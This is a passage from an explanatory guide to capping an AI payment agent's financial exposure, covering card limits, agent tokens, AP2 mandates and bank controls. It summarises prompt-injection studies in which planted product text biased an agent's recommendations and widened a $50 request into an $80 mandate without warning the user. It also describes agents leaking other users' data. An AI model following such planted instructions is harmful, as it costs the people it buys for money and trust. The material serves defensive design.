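| Other purchases that the cardholder makes remotely, such as online | 15% |

Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures*, a guide for businesses that issue cards through the company, explains that Airwallex, as the issuer, must honor captures within these tolerances even when they take a purchase over the spending limit.

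Ten approved purchases of $200 reach the firm's $2,000 monthly limit. If all ten are from online shops, they can settle at $230 each, or $2,300 in total. If they are from restaurants or other merchants with a 20% tolerance, the total can reach $2,400. Stripe's running total includes captures, so an over-capture early in the month should use up some of the limit. Spending reaches these totals only if the captures come after all ten purchases are approved.

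This arithmetic doesn't work for vehicle rental, because $75 is 37.5% of a $200 authorization and a larger share of any smaller one. A firm whose agent doesn't rent cars should leave vehicle rental off its list of allowed categories.

How far a charge can exceed the authorized amount also depends on the card network. For Mastercard, Checkout.com lists only one over-capture tolerance, 20% for US cards at US restaurants and fast-food outlets, so a $2,000 office-supplies purchase should settle at $2,000. Visa requires the settled amount to match the authorized amount for transactions within the European Economic Area, for certain supplier payments on its purchasing cards, and whenever the issuer has approved only part of the requested amount.

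Some merchants request a further authorization instead of over-capturing. Visa advises merchants to do this when the final price is higher than the estimate. This is better for the firm because Stripe can decline the extra amount and leave the original approval in place.

Merchants can also charge more than the rules allow. In an example from Stripe, a merchant gets approval for $75 and then charges $92. The excess is 22.7% of the approved amount, above every percentage in Visa's table, yet the charge settles and the business has to dispute the $17. Checkout.com rejects charges above the permitted amount, but the firm can't choose which payment processor its suppliers use. The firm can have software compare each settled amount with the approved one and report any difference to a person.

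### Purchases that arrive together

Stripe adds up a card's spending on a "best-effort basis", and the total can lag by up to 30 seconds. Few people make several purchases in 30 seconds, but an agent easily can.

Suppose the agent has spent $1,800 of its $2,000 monthly cap and then places six $200 orders within half a minute. Stripe may compare each order with the old total of $1,800 and approve all six. The month's approvals then total $3,000, and if merchants capture 15% more than was authorized, the charges can settle at $3,450.

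The same calculation works for any card. Let C be the limit for the period, p the cap per purchase, n the largest number of purchases that could arrive within the lag, and t the over-capture tolerance. Then:

**most that can settle in a period = (C + (n − 1) × p) × (1 + t)**

If purchases arrive one at a time, n is 1 and the result is $2,300, as before. The firm can enforce one-at-a-time approval with its live check if the server keeps its own total and records each approval before it processes the next request. The server then never relies on Stripe's delayed figure. For a firm without a server, the simplest remedy is a lower cap per purchase.

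This figure should replace the plain $2,000 in the firm's worst-case loss. A two-day compromise that spans the end of a month falls in two periods, so it could cost $4,600. If six purchases fall inside the lag each month, it could cost $6,900. Both amounts are below the $10,000 loss limit, but the second leaves only $3,100 of it for everything else the agent can pay.

### Captures without approval

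A forced capture is a charge that the merchant's bank submits without an approved authorization. Stripe's *The Transaction object* notes that this is possible in some cases. The usual legitimate example is a purchase on a plane, where the card terminal often has no internet connection, so the airline provides the item and sends the charge after landing. The purchasing-software company Procurify uses this example in *Spending card (negative balance)* to explain why its customers can't block forced captures. Procurify also warns that a merchant may capture a payment after a decline, and that some forced captures are fraudulent.

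Cancelling the card doesn't prevent a forced capture. In one case Stripe describes, a single-use card pays for a $15 purchase and Stripe cancels it, but a forced capture of $5 then arrives. Network rules require Stripe to process the charge, and the business may have to dispute it. A technical fault can also let an unwanted charge through. Stripe sometimes declines a purchase but can't reach the card network. The network then approves the purchase, and the merchant can collect the money.

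The sum leaves out forced captures because the issuer doesn't compare them with any limit, so they have no C. They can even exceed the card's balance. However, the agent can't force a capture by itself. A merchant has to do it through a bank, which makes the culprit easier to trace. The risk therefore depends on which merchants hold the card number. This is another reason to use single-use cards at unfamiliar shops, since the firm can treat any second charge on one as suspect.

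Network fees are unlikely to deter a dishonest merchant. Merchant Cost Consulting's *Industry News* reports that in January 2026 Mastercard introduced a fee of $0.09 for each transaction submitted without prior authorization. The firm running the agent therefore needs an alert for any charge with no matching authorization. It can test the alert before the agent goes live by using the tool in Stripe's *Create a test-mode force capture* to simulate a charge of any amount.

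Mastercard has begun to offer a stronger remedy. *Simple connections, smarter controls* describes limits on amounts and merchant categories that apply at clearing, the stage when the merchant's claim passes through the network to the issuer. If a charge breaks the limits, the issuer can block it before it settles. In July, Mastercard (2026) announced enhanced clearing controls and other additions, with Citi the first to launch the new features. These controls belong to a platform for corporate virtual cards, so a small firm can use them only if its issuer does. The firm should ask its issuer whether it uses them and whether they stop a forced capture.

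### A prepaid balance or a credit line

The card's funding determines M, the most money that the route can reach. With a prepaid card, the firm loads money in advance and the issuer declines purchases that the balance can't cover. With a credit line, the issuer lends money up to a limit and bills the firm later.

A prepaid card is usually safer for an agent because the balance still limits approvals if someone gets another setting wrong. If the firm loads $2,000 and forgets to set a monthly limit, the agent can get approval for about $2,000 of purchases. With a $25,000 credit line, the same mistake could cost $25,000. A lender may also raise a credit limit, as Stripe did for Muse's users at Meta's request.

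The protection disappears if the balance refills automatically, so the firm should turn off or limit automatic top-ups. It should also check whether other cards draw on the same balance. If the firm keeps $15,000 in that balance for its employees' cards, M for the agent's card is $15,000.

One advantage of credit in an emergency is that the firm's cash stays in its bank account until the bill is due, which gives the firm some time to dispute a charge before paying it.

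A prepaid balance can go negative. If the firm loads $2,000, the agent spends all of it at online shops, and the shops then capture 15% more than was authorized, the balance would fall to minus $300. Airwallex advises businesses to keep enough in the wallet for such charges, and Procurify has customers cancel an overdrawn card or top it up before closing it. The firm should expect to owe the difference, so it needs a small reserve, preferably in an account the agent's card can't draw on.

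A debit card on the operating account would be the worst choice, because M would then be the firm's whole $250,000. Only the card's own limits would keep the agent from spending the payroll money.

### What the issuer can and can't see

A card with these settings is good at limiting how much an agent can spend, whatever made the agent go wrong. The merchant list also reduces the number of places the money can go.

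The card does much less to ensure that a purchase makes sense. For example, the issuer may approve two identical orders because each is within the limit. The firm's live check can catch some of these mistakes if it has accurate order records to compare them with. The tokens that card networks now issue for agents can add some information about what the owner wanted. Someone at the firm still has to compare the receipts with what arrived.

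The issuer also can't see payments that don't use its card, such as the firm's $40,000 a month in supplier payments. Even at an online checkout, the agent might use a different card. If the firm saved the owner's personal card in its account with the shop years ago, the agent might use that one because the shop selects it by default.

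## Using agent tokens and signed payment mandates

An issuer approves or declines a purchase without knowing what the agent's owner asked for. In 2025 and 2026, card networks and technology companies began building ways to send that information with the payment. One is the agent token, a substitute for the card number that works for only one agent, within limits that a network or payments company checks. Another is the payment mandate, a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to pay, which other parties check before money moves.

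Neither agent tokens nor signed payment mandates replace the firm's capped card. When a token stands in for that card, the issuer still has to authorize each purchase, so the limits of $200 per purchase and $2,000 per month apply.

### A card number for one agent

Suppose the firm wants its agent to buy a $180 label printer through Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's program for agents. Someone at the firm enrolls the card, and Visa creates a token that only this agent can use. That person then uses a passkey, a login credential typically unlocked with a fingerprint or face scan, to approve an instruction such as "buy one label printer for up to $200."

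Once the agent finds a printer, it requests payment credentials for a specific amount at a specific merchant. Visa compares this request with the approved instruction. When the merchant asks for authorization, Visa compares the charge with the credentials it gave the agent. A charge for $640, or one from a different merchant, should fail this second comparison.

Visa keeps these limits outside the agent. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can preset dollar limits and merchant categories, or ask for a prompt before a purchase, and the settings load into Visa's processing network. Bank of America's developer documentation requires each purchase instruction to include a decline threshold and an end time. Users can also change an instruction later, so the passkey should be on a device the agent can't operate.

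The merchant comparison is difficult in practice because the agent identifies a shop in one way, perhaps by its web address, and the shop's bank identifies it in another. Visa says a mechanism must link the two identifiers. If many sellers share one marketplace's identifier, the comparison can't distinguish between them, and the firm has to rely on the amount limit.

When Mastercard launched its Agent Pay program in April 2025, it required agents to register and pass verification before they could pay. Mastercard also defines purchase data that can be sent with an order, including the cart's contents, a transaction limit and how long the user's approval is valid. This data gives the merchant an audit trail. An agent's owner should ask the issuer whether anyone declines purchases that exceed the stated limit, because a record of the limit is only useful after the purchase.

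Stripe's shared payment token applies to a single seller. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes it as a limited reference to a payment method in the agent's Stripe account. The agent passes the token to a seller without revealing the card number. In an example from *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, the token names one seller, has a maximum of $10, and expires a day after it is created. Stripe also records how much the seller has captured under the token.

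The business running the agent sets the token's limits when it creates the token with its secret Stripe key. If the language model chooses the seller and the maximum amount, a manipulated model can choose the wrong seller or set the maximum too high. Ordinary software should fill in both from an order that a person has approved, and the model should have no access to the key.

| | Visa Intelligent Commerce | Mastercard Agent Pay | Stripe shared payment token |
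|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Token works for one registered agent | Only verified agents can pay | Token comes from one agent business's Stripe account |
| Merchant | Merchant named in the credential request | Purchase data describes the cart | One seller's account |
| Amount | Specific amount, within the user's instruction | Transaction limit in the purchase data | Maximum in one currency |
| Time | End time on the instruction | Validity period in the purchase data | Expiry time |
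| Who checks | Visa, when the agent requests credentials and when the merchant requests authorization | Mastercard verifies the agent; merchants receive the purchase data | Stripe |
| Availability | Live for companies that Visa has approved; some parts in pilot | Launched in 2025; Mastercard is still adding tools for signed user instructions | Private preview as of June 2026 |

Tying a token to one agent mainly protects against theft, because a thief who copies the token can't use it from another program. It does little against a steered agent, because that agent is using its own token. The limits on merchant and amount matter more in that case.

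A small firm will usually get network tokens through the company that provides its agent. Visa requires agent companies to pass certification and register their agents before they can handle live purchases. It accepts only cards enrolled in its token system, so the firm should ask its issuer whether its virtual cards qualify. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) still labels the passkey service a pilot that may contain bugs. Stripe can obtain agent tokens from both networks, American Banker reports, so an agent company doesn't have to connect to each one.

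Shared payment tokens can also represent payment methods other than cards. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that the lenders Affirm and Klarna had both adopted them. An owner who connects a loan account gives the agent a second way to spend, which needs its own limit.

### Buying with the user present

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2 is an open set of rules for recording a user's approval in a form that other companies can verify.

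AP2 splits the approval into a signed Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a signed Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies what it may pay. Either mandate can be closed, covering one finished order, or open, setting limits for an order the agent hasn't yet put together.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* involves four parties besides the user: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, and a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, that supplies the means of payment. The protocol also requires the user to review and approve the mandates on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model may run.

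If someone at the firm is present when the agent buys the label printer, the purchase goes as follows.

1. The agent puts the printer in a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the items and the $180 price.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from those the credential provider offers.
3. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, both containing a hash of the signed checkout.
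4. The trusted surface displays the drafts. The user confirms with, say, a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends that token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

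A hash is a short code that software computes from a document. Changing the price from $180 to $280 changes the hash, so a mandate for the $180 checkout fails verification with the $280 one. The hash also links the two mandates, so nobody can use a Payment Mandate for the printer to pay for something else.

The user can sign in step 4 with a digital credential from an outside issuer, or the company that provides the agent can sign after obtaining the user's consent. If the company signs, AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires it to keep its signing key away from the agent. The user must then trust the same company to supply the agent and to vouch that the user approved the agent's actions. If the agent can control the user's browser, the user should give approval on a separate phone.

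### Buying after the user has left

A user may want the agent to buy toner when the price drops, which could happen at night. For such a purchase, the user signs open mandates in advance. These include limits and the agent's public key, which other parties use to check that a later signature came from this agent. Once the agent has assembled an order, it signs closed mandates with its own secret key and presents both sets of mandates.

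The open Payment Mandate can limit the amount, payees, payment methods and dates, and the open Checkout Mandate can limit the merchants and items. In an example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user lets the agent buy a specific pair of shoes from one merchant within the next hour, and the matching Payment Mandate allows up to $200. The agent then signs a closed mandate for $199.

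| Who checks | What they receive | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate | The signatures, the hash of the latest checkout, and any limits on merchants and items |
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Payment Mandate | The signatures, and any limits on amount, payee, payment method and date |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment token, which can contain the Payment Mandate | That the token is for this checkout |

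A verifier that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failed. It can then request that the user return to approve the finished order, which is a sensible default for a purchase nobody anticipated.

Unlike an ordinary card, a mandate can limit which items the agent buys. If the owner approved a lamp, the merchant should reject an order for candles. But the merchant checks the items, and a dishonest merchant gains from skipping the check. Payment companies normally don't see the item list, for privacy reasons. They would still enforce the amount and payee limits, which would cap the firm's loss on the wrong goods at the mandate's maximum.

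Companies can also misread the units of a spending limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for a purchase in cents, yet one of its examples gives the figure as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes 20000 to mean $200 and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000. A test purchase just above $200 would reveal the mistake.

### Two purchases under one mandate

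AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* holds that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and concludes that "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers." Most of AP2's checks follow from this assumption. The agent can draft a mandate but can't sign it for the user, and it can't change a signed mandate without invalidating the signature.

Repeated use of a mandate is harder to prevent. Suppose the firm signs an open mandate for one toner order of up to $200, valid for a week, and a steered agent places ten such orders. A verifier that checks each order separately will find it within the limit.

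Under AP2, the agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. AP2 also requires receipts to be protected from changes by the language model. The credential provider, the network and the payment processor may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. The main duty to prevent them therefore falls on the shopping agent, which AP2 also treats as a potential attacker.

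The design is less contradictory than it sounds because a shopping agent includes ordinary software as well as a language model. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that this software hold the agent's key and verify each closed mandate before signing it. The software can then refuse the second toner order regardless of the model's output. An owner needs to know whether the agent's provider has built it this way, and whether the credential provider also rejects repeats. If neither provider blocks them, all ten orders could go through, and the firm would lose $2,000 before the card's monthly cap stopped the spending.

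Some repeat purchases are legitimate. For a monthly toner order, the firm could allow 12 purchases and set a total budget of $1,000. A verifier can enforce the budget only if it keeps a running total of what it has approved under that mandate. If two credential providers both accept the mandate and keep separate totals, the agent might be able to spend the budget twice, so it is safer to name a single payment method in the mandate.

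### What researchers found

Two groups have attacked their own implementations of AP2. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested version 0.1 with the user present. The system had four agents, all running on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

In ten trials without an attack, the agent recommended suitable shoes. The researchers then planted an instruction in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of these, the product clearly contradicted the user's request, for example by being the wrong brand. All the resulting mandates were still valid.

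In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data. The system disclosed another user's data in two trials and made partial attempts to do so in three more. The remedy is to have ordinary software check a user's identity before releasing any data. The researchers also recommend screening product descriptions and other outside text for planted instructions before the model reads them.

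The study is small and uses one older model, so its rates may not apply to agents now on sale. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74% at the usual 95% bound. The ranking test measured what the agent recommended. A user who was present would still have to approve the cart, and one who cared about the brand might have noticed.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 in August. They divided a purchase into five phases, considered five ways of arranging the agents and tools, and listed 48 threats. They rated severity by averaging a standard score for software flaws with a score for agent features such as autonomy and tool use. For example, planted text that influences a mandate before it is signed received 8.3 and 6.5. They reduced the average slightly, to 7.2, because the attack had been demonstrated but not observed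 in production.

Eight threats scored at least 7.0, the threshold for "high," in at least one arrangement. Repeated use of a mandate scored below that, at 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several. Eight outside raters later rated the underlying factors for a sample of the threats. The severity bands that the researchers calculated from those answers matched the original bands in 111 of 120 ratings.

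These scores apply to a system without added safeguards and aren't estimates of how often an attack would succeed. The researchers ran five demonstrations covering the eight high-rated threats, using their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. They didn't test whether an issuer or card network would have stopped the resulting payments.

### How a $50 request became an $80 limit

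In one demonstration, a user asks a shopping agent for a camera costing no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. The agent consists of several models, one of which compares each proposed mandate with the user's request and is supposed to raise an alarm if they differ.

Three weaknesses combine. A software update has loosened the checking model's instructions, so it now accepts differences that the context seems to justify. The merchant's catalog contains such a justification, a claim that the purchase may need extra headroom. The merchant's price tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee, and the agent's software copies the range into the draft mandate.

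The trusted surface shows the $80 maximum and the lack of a payee restriction, but presents both as leeway for checkout. The agent gives the user no warning, and the user signs. Later the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the price is within the signed limit.

Aviv and colleagues propose a remedy for each weakness. A fixed rule outside the model should determine whether a mandate differs from the request, and the provider should keep a record of every change to the models' instructions. Software may use a merchant's text to find a price, but never to raise a limit or remove a restriction. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate allows any payee, and reject a maximum higher than the user requested unless the user explicitly agrees to it.

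The limit on the firm's card would provide another safeguard. If a merchant turned a $200 request into a $320 mandate in the same way, the issuer would still decline the charge. But the $80 in the camera example is below the limit, so the card wouldn't help there.

The other four demonstrations involve weaknesses that mostly only providers can fix.

| Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A competitor's server received price requests intended for another company's tool, and the credential provider then accepted its calls without checking its role | Tie each tool name to one server, and require every call to carry a signature showing the caller's role |
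| A credential provider stored several merchants' payment tokens together and gave one merchant a token belonging to another merchant's customer | Label each token with its merchant and check the label before releasing it |
| An agent accepted a lookalike identifier and fell back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer protection against reuse | Require an exact match, and stop the purchase if there isn't one |
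| A fraudster's agent supplied its own risk data, including a false claim that the cardholder had passed an extra identity check | Accept risk data only with a signature from an authorized source |

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that looks for such weaknesses in an AP2 system. In four test setups, it found between half and all of the weaknesses they had planted. A provider will probably learn something from running it, but a clean result doesn't prove the system is safe.

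### What a signature can limit

AP2's designers and its critics appear to disagree about how much protection this gives. The designers write that even when an agent chooses badly, the checks on signed limits keep the worst-case financial impact "strictly bounded." Debi and colleagues argue that the signatures protect how a purchase is carried out but leave the decision behind it open to manipulation. Aviv and colleagues similarly found that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

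The designers and critics can both be right because they describe different stages. The designers' claim is about what happens after the user signs. In the camera example, a verifier that follows the rules would refuse a charge of $81, so the loss has a limit. The critics are concerned with how the amount got into the mandate. A dishonest merchant influenced it, and the user approved $30 more than the original request.

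The designers' claim also depends on conditions that an owner should check. The verifiers have to evaluate every limit, and someone has to prevent repeated use. The mandate also has to include the limits the owner needs. For example, a mandate without a payee restriction limits the amount but lets the money go to any merchant.

The firm should therefore calculate its worst-case loss by multiplying the figure in the signed mandate by the number of purchases the verifiers would accept under it. It should use the signed figure even if the owner intended a lower one. The best protection is for the owner to type the maximum and choose the payees directly on the trusted surface. If the provider's software only lets the owner approve a draft from the agent, the owner should first write down the intended figure, then compare it with the one in the draft.

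When the user is present, they sign for the exact price on the screen, so a merchant has no unused spending limit to exploit. The agent may still have recommended the wrong product, so the user's presence protects better against overcharging than against a biased recommendation. The firm could require the user to be present only for expensive or unfamiliar goods.

### When a shop doesn't support mandates

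Most of this protection depends on other companies adopting it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced in April that it would develop standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's open specification for recording what a user approved. FIDO Alliance (2026) describes both as initial contributions, so details may change. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, which sets rules for how agents deal with shops, mandates apply only when both the business and the agent's platform support them.

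A shop that doesn't support mandates can return an error, and AP2 allows the agent's software to fall back to an ordinary purchase. If the agent also has a plain card number, it might then pay without the mandate's limits. The firm can have its software send such purchases to a person, or let the agent complete them only with a single-use card capped at the price of the order.

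## Controlling what leaves the bank account

Card limits and payment mandates don't protect the $250,000 in the firm's operating account from ACH pulls or from pushes sent through online banking. Banks offer controls on both, but usually as separate services. A firm that has signed up only to block pulls may wrongly think a compromised agent can't move money out of the account.

### How the bank screens a pull

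Each ACH debit arrives with an amount, a code for the type of payment, and the name and ID of the company collecting the money. The bank's software can compare these details with the customer's instructions before it pays.

The strictest instruction is a debit block, which has the bank return every ACH debit. Citi recommends one to its business customers because they can't always check their accounts daily, as they should, and they have very little time to return a bad debit once the bank has paid it.

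A full block on the operating account would stop the electricity company from drawing its monthly payment of about $90. The firm could instead use a debit filter, which lets only listed companies pull money, often up to a set amount. If the firm lists the electricity company with a maximum of $150, the bank will pay the usual bill and stop one for $900. The bank will also stop a $49 debit from an unlisted software company, even if the agent signed the firm up by typing the account number into a web form.

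Many banks add a review list, called positive pay. The bank holds each debit that doesn't match the filter until someone at the firm decides whether to pay or return it.

A filter's maximum normally applies to each debit, so the electricity company could take $150 several times. The Bank of North Dakota's *ACH Positive Pay Guide* (2026) describes a filter that expires after a set number of payments. A limit of 12 payments would cap the electricity company's total at $1,800, though all 12 could arrive in the same week.

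Company IDs are case-sensitive at Chase, and BND warns that one payee, such as the IRS, may use several. A payment processor may also collect for many businesses under one ID, so the firm should check whose debits an ID covers before listing it.

### When nobody answers

Positive pay has a daily deadline, and banks differ in what they do with a debit that nobody has reviewed by then. BND's deadline is noon Central time, after which it returns the debit. According to Eastern Bank's *ACH Positive Pay* (2022), customers have until 8 p.m., and the bank also returns unreviewed debits by default, but it carries same-day debits over to the next business day. In Chase's *ACH Debit Block Go-To Guide*, the deadline is 9 p.m. Eastern, and the bank then pays or blocks the debit according to the customer's settings.

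Where the firm can choose, it should have the bank return unreviewed debits. If the bank wrongly returns the debit for an electricity bill, the firm has to make a phone call and perhaps pay a late fee, whereas a wrongly paid debit could take most of the firm's balance.

An approval can also allow more than the reviewer intended. When an Eastern Bank customer chooses to pay a held debit, such as a $49 software subscription, the bank automatically creates a rule that lets the same company withdraw any amount in the future, with no end date. The reviewer can prevent this by clearing a checkbox or entering a maximum before confirming.

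### Who can edit the list

An agent that can edit the list of companies allowed to debit the account can add a new one. Old National's *Small Business ACH Blocks & Filters* lets any user with the right permission change or delete a rule. Citi offers dual approval for both held debits and filter changes, in which one user prepares a payment or change and a different user approves it.

*ACH Blocks and Positive Pay*, documentation from the banking-software company Jack Henry, describes a stricter arrangement in which Jack Henry's own staff set up the block. An agent with the customer's login would then have to persuade a person at another company to remove it. The firm can ask its bank for something similar. At the least, the agent's login shouldn't include permission to edit filters or decide on held debits, and the bank should send its alerts to an inbox the agent can't read.

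### Payments the agent sends

All of these settings apply to payments that outsiders start. Jack Henry states this and allows the customer's own company ID by default, "so that you may originate ACH payments without issue." The default is sensible because it keeps the block from interfering with the firm's own payroll. But any ACH payments the agent sends from the firm's account also go out under the firm's ID, so the debit block doesn't affect them.

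Some owners can't yet let an agent send payments. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money. If an agent can send payments, the firm needs a second set of controls.

A firm can start by turning off payment rails it doesn't use. With Huntington's *Wire Block*, the bank rejects any outgoing wire from the account. Huntington offers its check block and ACH controls separately, so a firm that blocks wires still has to address checks and ACH payments. It should also ask whether the block covers instant transfers, since a bank may not count them as wires.

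The bank can usually set a daily limit on the rails that stay open. The firm should find out whether the limit applies to the whole account or separately to each user and rail, because three rails with a $2,000 limit each allow $6,000 a day. Instant transfers also run at all hours, including weekends. If an agent goes wrong on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, a $2,000 daily limit allows $8,000 to leave over four calendar days. A lower limit on instant transfers would reduce that amount, as would blocking them outside office hours if the bank can arrange it.

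A list of approved payees protects better against a steered agent, because the agent can't send money to a stranger's account. The list should fix each supplier's account number as well as its name. The federal rules in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022) let a Federal Reserve Bank that holds the recipient's account rely on the number even if the number belongs to someone other than the person named, as long as the bank doesn't know about the mismatch. Only a person should be able to add a payee or change an account number, and only after confirming the details with the supplier by phone. A limit on the amount is still needed, because the agent can overpay an approved payee.

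### A second person at the bank

Dual approval suits the firm's supplier payments because preparing them is most of the work, and the agent can do that without being able to send them. The agent prepares the month's payments under its own login, and the bank holds them until the owner releases them with a different one. The firm should confirm with its bank that no user can both prepare and release payments, and that changes to payees and limits also need two users.

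The bank can't tell whether two logins belong to two people. If the owner's password is in the agent's browser and the bank's codes arrive in a mailbox the agent reads, the agent can both prepare and release a payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) likewise warns that a company that gives one AI access to email, purchasing and payment systems can reduce financial controls built up over decades to a single identity.

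Two honest people can also approve a bad payment if both rely on the same false record. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) quotes a company that received fake invoices from a scammer who had taken over a supplier's mailbox. The invoices went through "in the normal way with all approval steps," and someone entered the scammer's bank details before the treasury department could confirm them. If an agent prepares both the payment and the summary that the owner reads, the owner is even less likely to notice a bad payment. The owner should compare the payee's account number with a record the agent can't edit.

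For ACH payments sent as a file, Citi offers a partial check that doesn't depend on careful reading. A user submits the approved totals separately, and the bank contacts the customer if the file's totals don't match. This would catch an extra $5,000 payment but not a change to a supplier's account number that leaves the total the same, so the list of approved payees is still necessary.

### Approval tied to the amount and payee

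The owner also needs to know that the bank will send the payment they approved. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires this for many electronic payments. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and it generates a single-use approval code that is valid only for that amount and payee.

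Suppose the owner uses a phone to approve a $1,150 payment to a paper supplier. If the agent then changes the amount to $11,500 or substitutes another payee, the bank has to refuse the code from that approval. As with a payment mandate, the owner should approve on a device that the agent can't operate. European rules allow a customer to use one phone for banking and everything else, but require the bank to reduce the risk this creates, for example by running the approval software in a separate secure environment.

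Batches get weaker protection. The code for a batch has to depend on the total and the specified payees, but the regulation doesn't mention the amount each payee receives. In principle, an agent could shift $3,000 from one approved supplier to another without changing the total or the list of payees. A batch may also be too long to read. Someone who submitted a question to the EBA, the European Union's banking authority, said that a single batch might contain thousands of account numbers. The firm has only 30 payments a month, so the owner could approve the largest ones individually.

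The regulation also lets banks skip this approval in several cases, and some of them matter for an agent.

| Payment | When the bank may skip the approval | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| To a trusted payee | The customer has already approved the payee's place on the list | Keep a limit on the amount |
| Repeated, same amount and payee | After the first payment in the series | Review the list of standing payments |
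| Small online payment | Up to €30 each, until a running total or count is reached | Keep a low daily limit |
| Between a customer's own accounts at one bank | Always | Leave the other accounts out of the agent's login |
| Low risk, in the bank's judgment | The bank's fraud rate and the amount are low enough | Ask the bank to require approval anyway |
| Through special corporate systems | Regulators are satisfied that the system is equally secure | Ask what replaces the approval |

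An American firm can ask its bank whether the approval screen shows the payee and amount, and whether changing either one cancels the approval. If the bank sends a code without naming the payment, the owner can't tell which payment the code will approve.

This kind of approval works well against changes made after the owner agrees to a payment. It does little against a false invoice, because the wrong payee on the screen will match the one on the invoice. AFP's survey supports calling the supplier as well. Of the organizations surveyed, 94% confirm transfer requests by calling a contact from their own records, and 63% rated the practice very effective, the highest share for any of the eight measures against email fraud.

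### How final each payment is

The payment rail determines what the firm can do if a bad payment gets through. An ACH credit, in which the firm pushes money to the recipient, gives it the best chance of getting the money back. Nacha, which writes the ACH network's rules, says in *Reversals and Enforcement* that a sender can reverse a payment for specific errors, including a duplicate payment, the wrong recipient or the wrong amount. The reversal has to reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement.

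Paying the same invoice twice is on this list of reversible errors, but making a payment the firm simply regrets is not, and the recipient's bank can return an improper reversal. Even a proper reversal may fail. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the recipient's bank doesn't have to process a reversal and may return it if the account is short of money, so a thief who empties the account quickly can keep the money.

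Wires give the sender less recourse. The Federal Reserve describes settlement on Fedwire, its wire service, as "immediate, final and irrevocable." Instant payments are just as final. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) lists both FedNow and its private competitor, RTP, as irrevocable, with a limit of $10 million per payment. Before accepting a FedNow payment, the recipient's bank can ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe the recipient isn't entitled to the money. Once it accepts, it has to credit the money immediately. Neither bank can then take the money back unilaterally, as the National Consumer Law Center pointed out in a letter on the service (NCLC, 2022).

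ACH is the better rail for an agent paying a supplier who can wait a day. The extra day also gives the owner a chance to notice a mistake before the money settles, unless the agent can choose same-day service. The firm should turn off same-day service if it doesn't need it. It can't rely on the network's cap, because Nacha (2026) announced that its members had voted to raise the same-day limit to $10 million per payment.

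### Where human fraudsters strike

Figures on human fraud give some idea of which payment methods attract attackers, but nobody has comparable figures for losses caused by agents. AFP surveyed 465 corporate finance professionals in January 2026, and 76% said their organizations had experienced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025. The second column of figures covers email fraud, in which criminals typically pose as suppliers or executives.

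| Payment type | Organizations reporting fraud by this method | Method used in email fraud, among organizations that experienced fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 58% | 33% |
| ACH pulls | 30% | 34% |
| Wires | 25% | 49% |
| Corporate credit cards | 21% | 10% |
| ACH pushes | 18% | 31% |
| Instant payments | 1% | 6% |

Email fraud is the closer comparison for a steered agent, since in both cases a false message leads to a payment. Wires were the most common payment method in email fraud, though their share fell from 63% in 2024 to 49%. The figures count organizations, so they don't show how risky a single payment is. The 1% for instant payments partly reflects how few companies use them, so it's poor evidence that an agent can use them safely.

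Even if the agent never writes a check, a criminal who learns the account number can forge one. An account that the firm uses only for electronic payments should have a check block.

### What Nacha's 2026 rules require

Nacha used to focus on unauthorized debits. In 2022 it concluded that frauds that cause money to be sent out had become the most significant threats to account holders, and it based its new monitoring rules on that conclusion. Nacha (2026) announced the first phase on March 20. That phase covers all banks that send ACH payments for customers, as well as the largest businesses and receiving banks. The second phase took practical effect on June 22 and covers everyone else except consumers.

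The firm itself is therefore subject to the rules. It needs procedures reasonably intended to identify ACH payments that are unauthorized or obtained under false pretenses, and it must review those procedures at least once a year. If the firm uses an agent, the review should cover the agent's payments and include a rule for confirming changes to suppliers' bank details.

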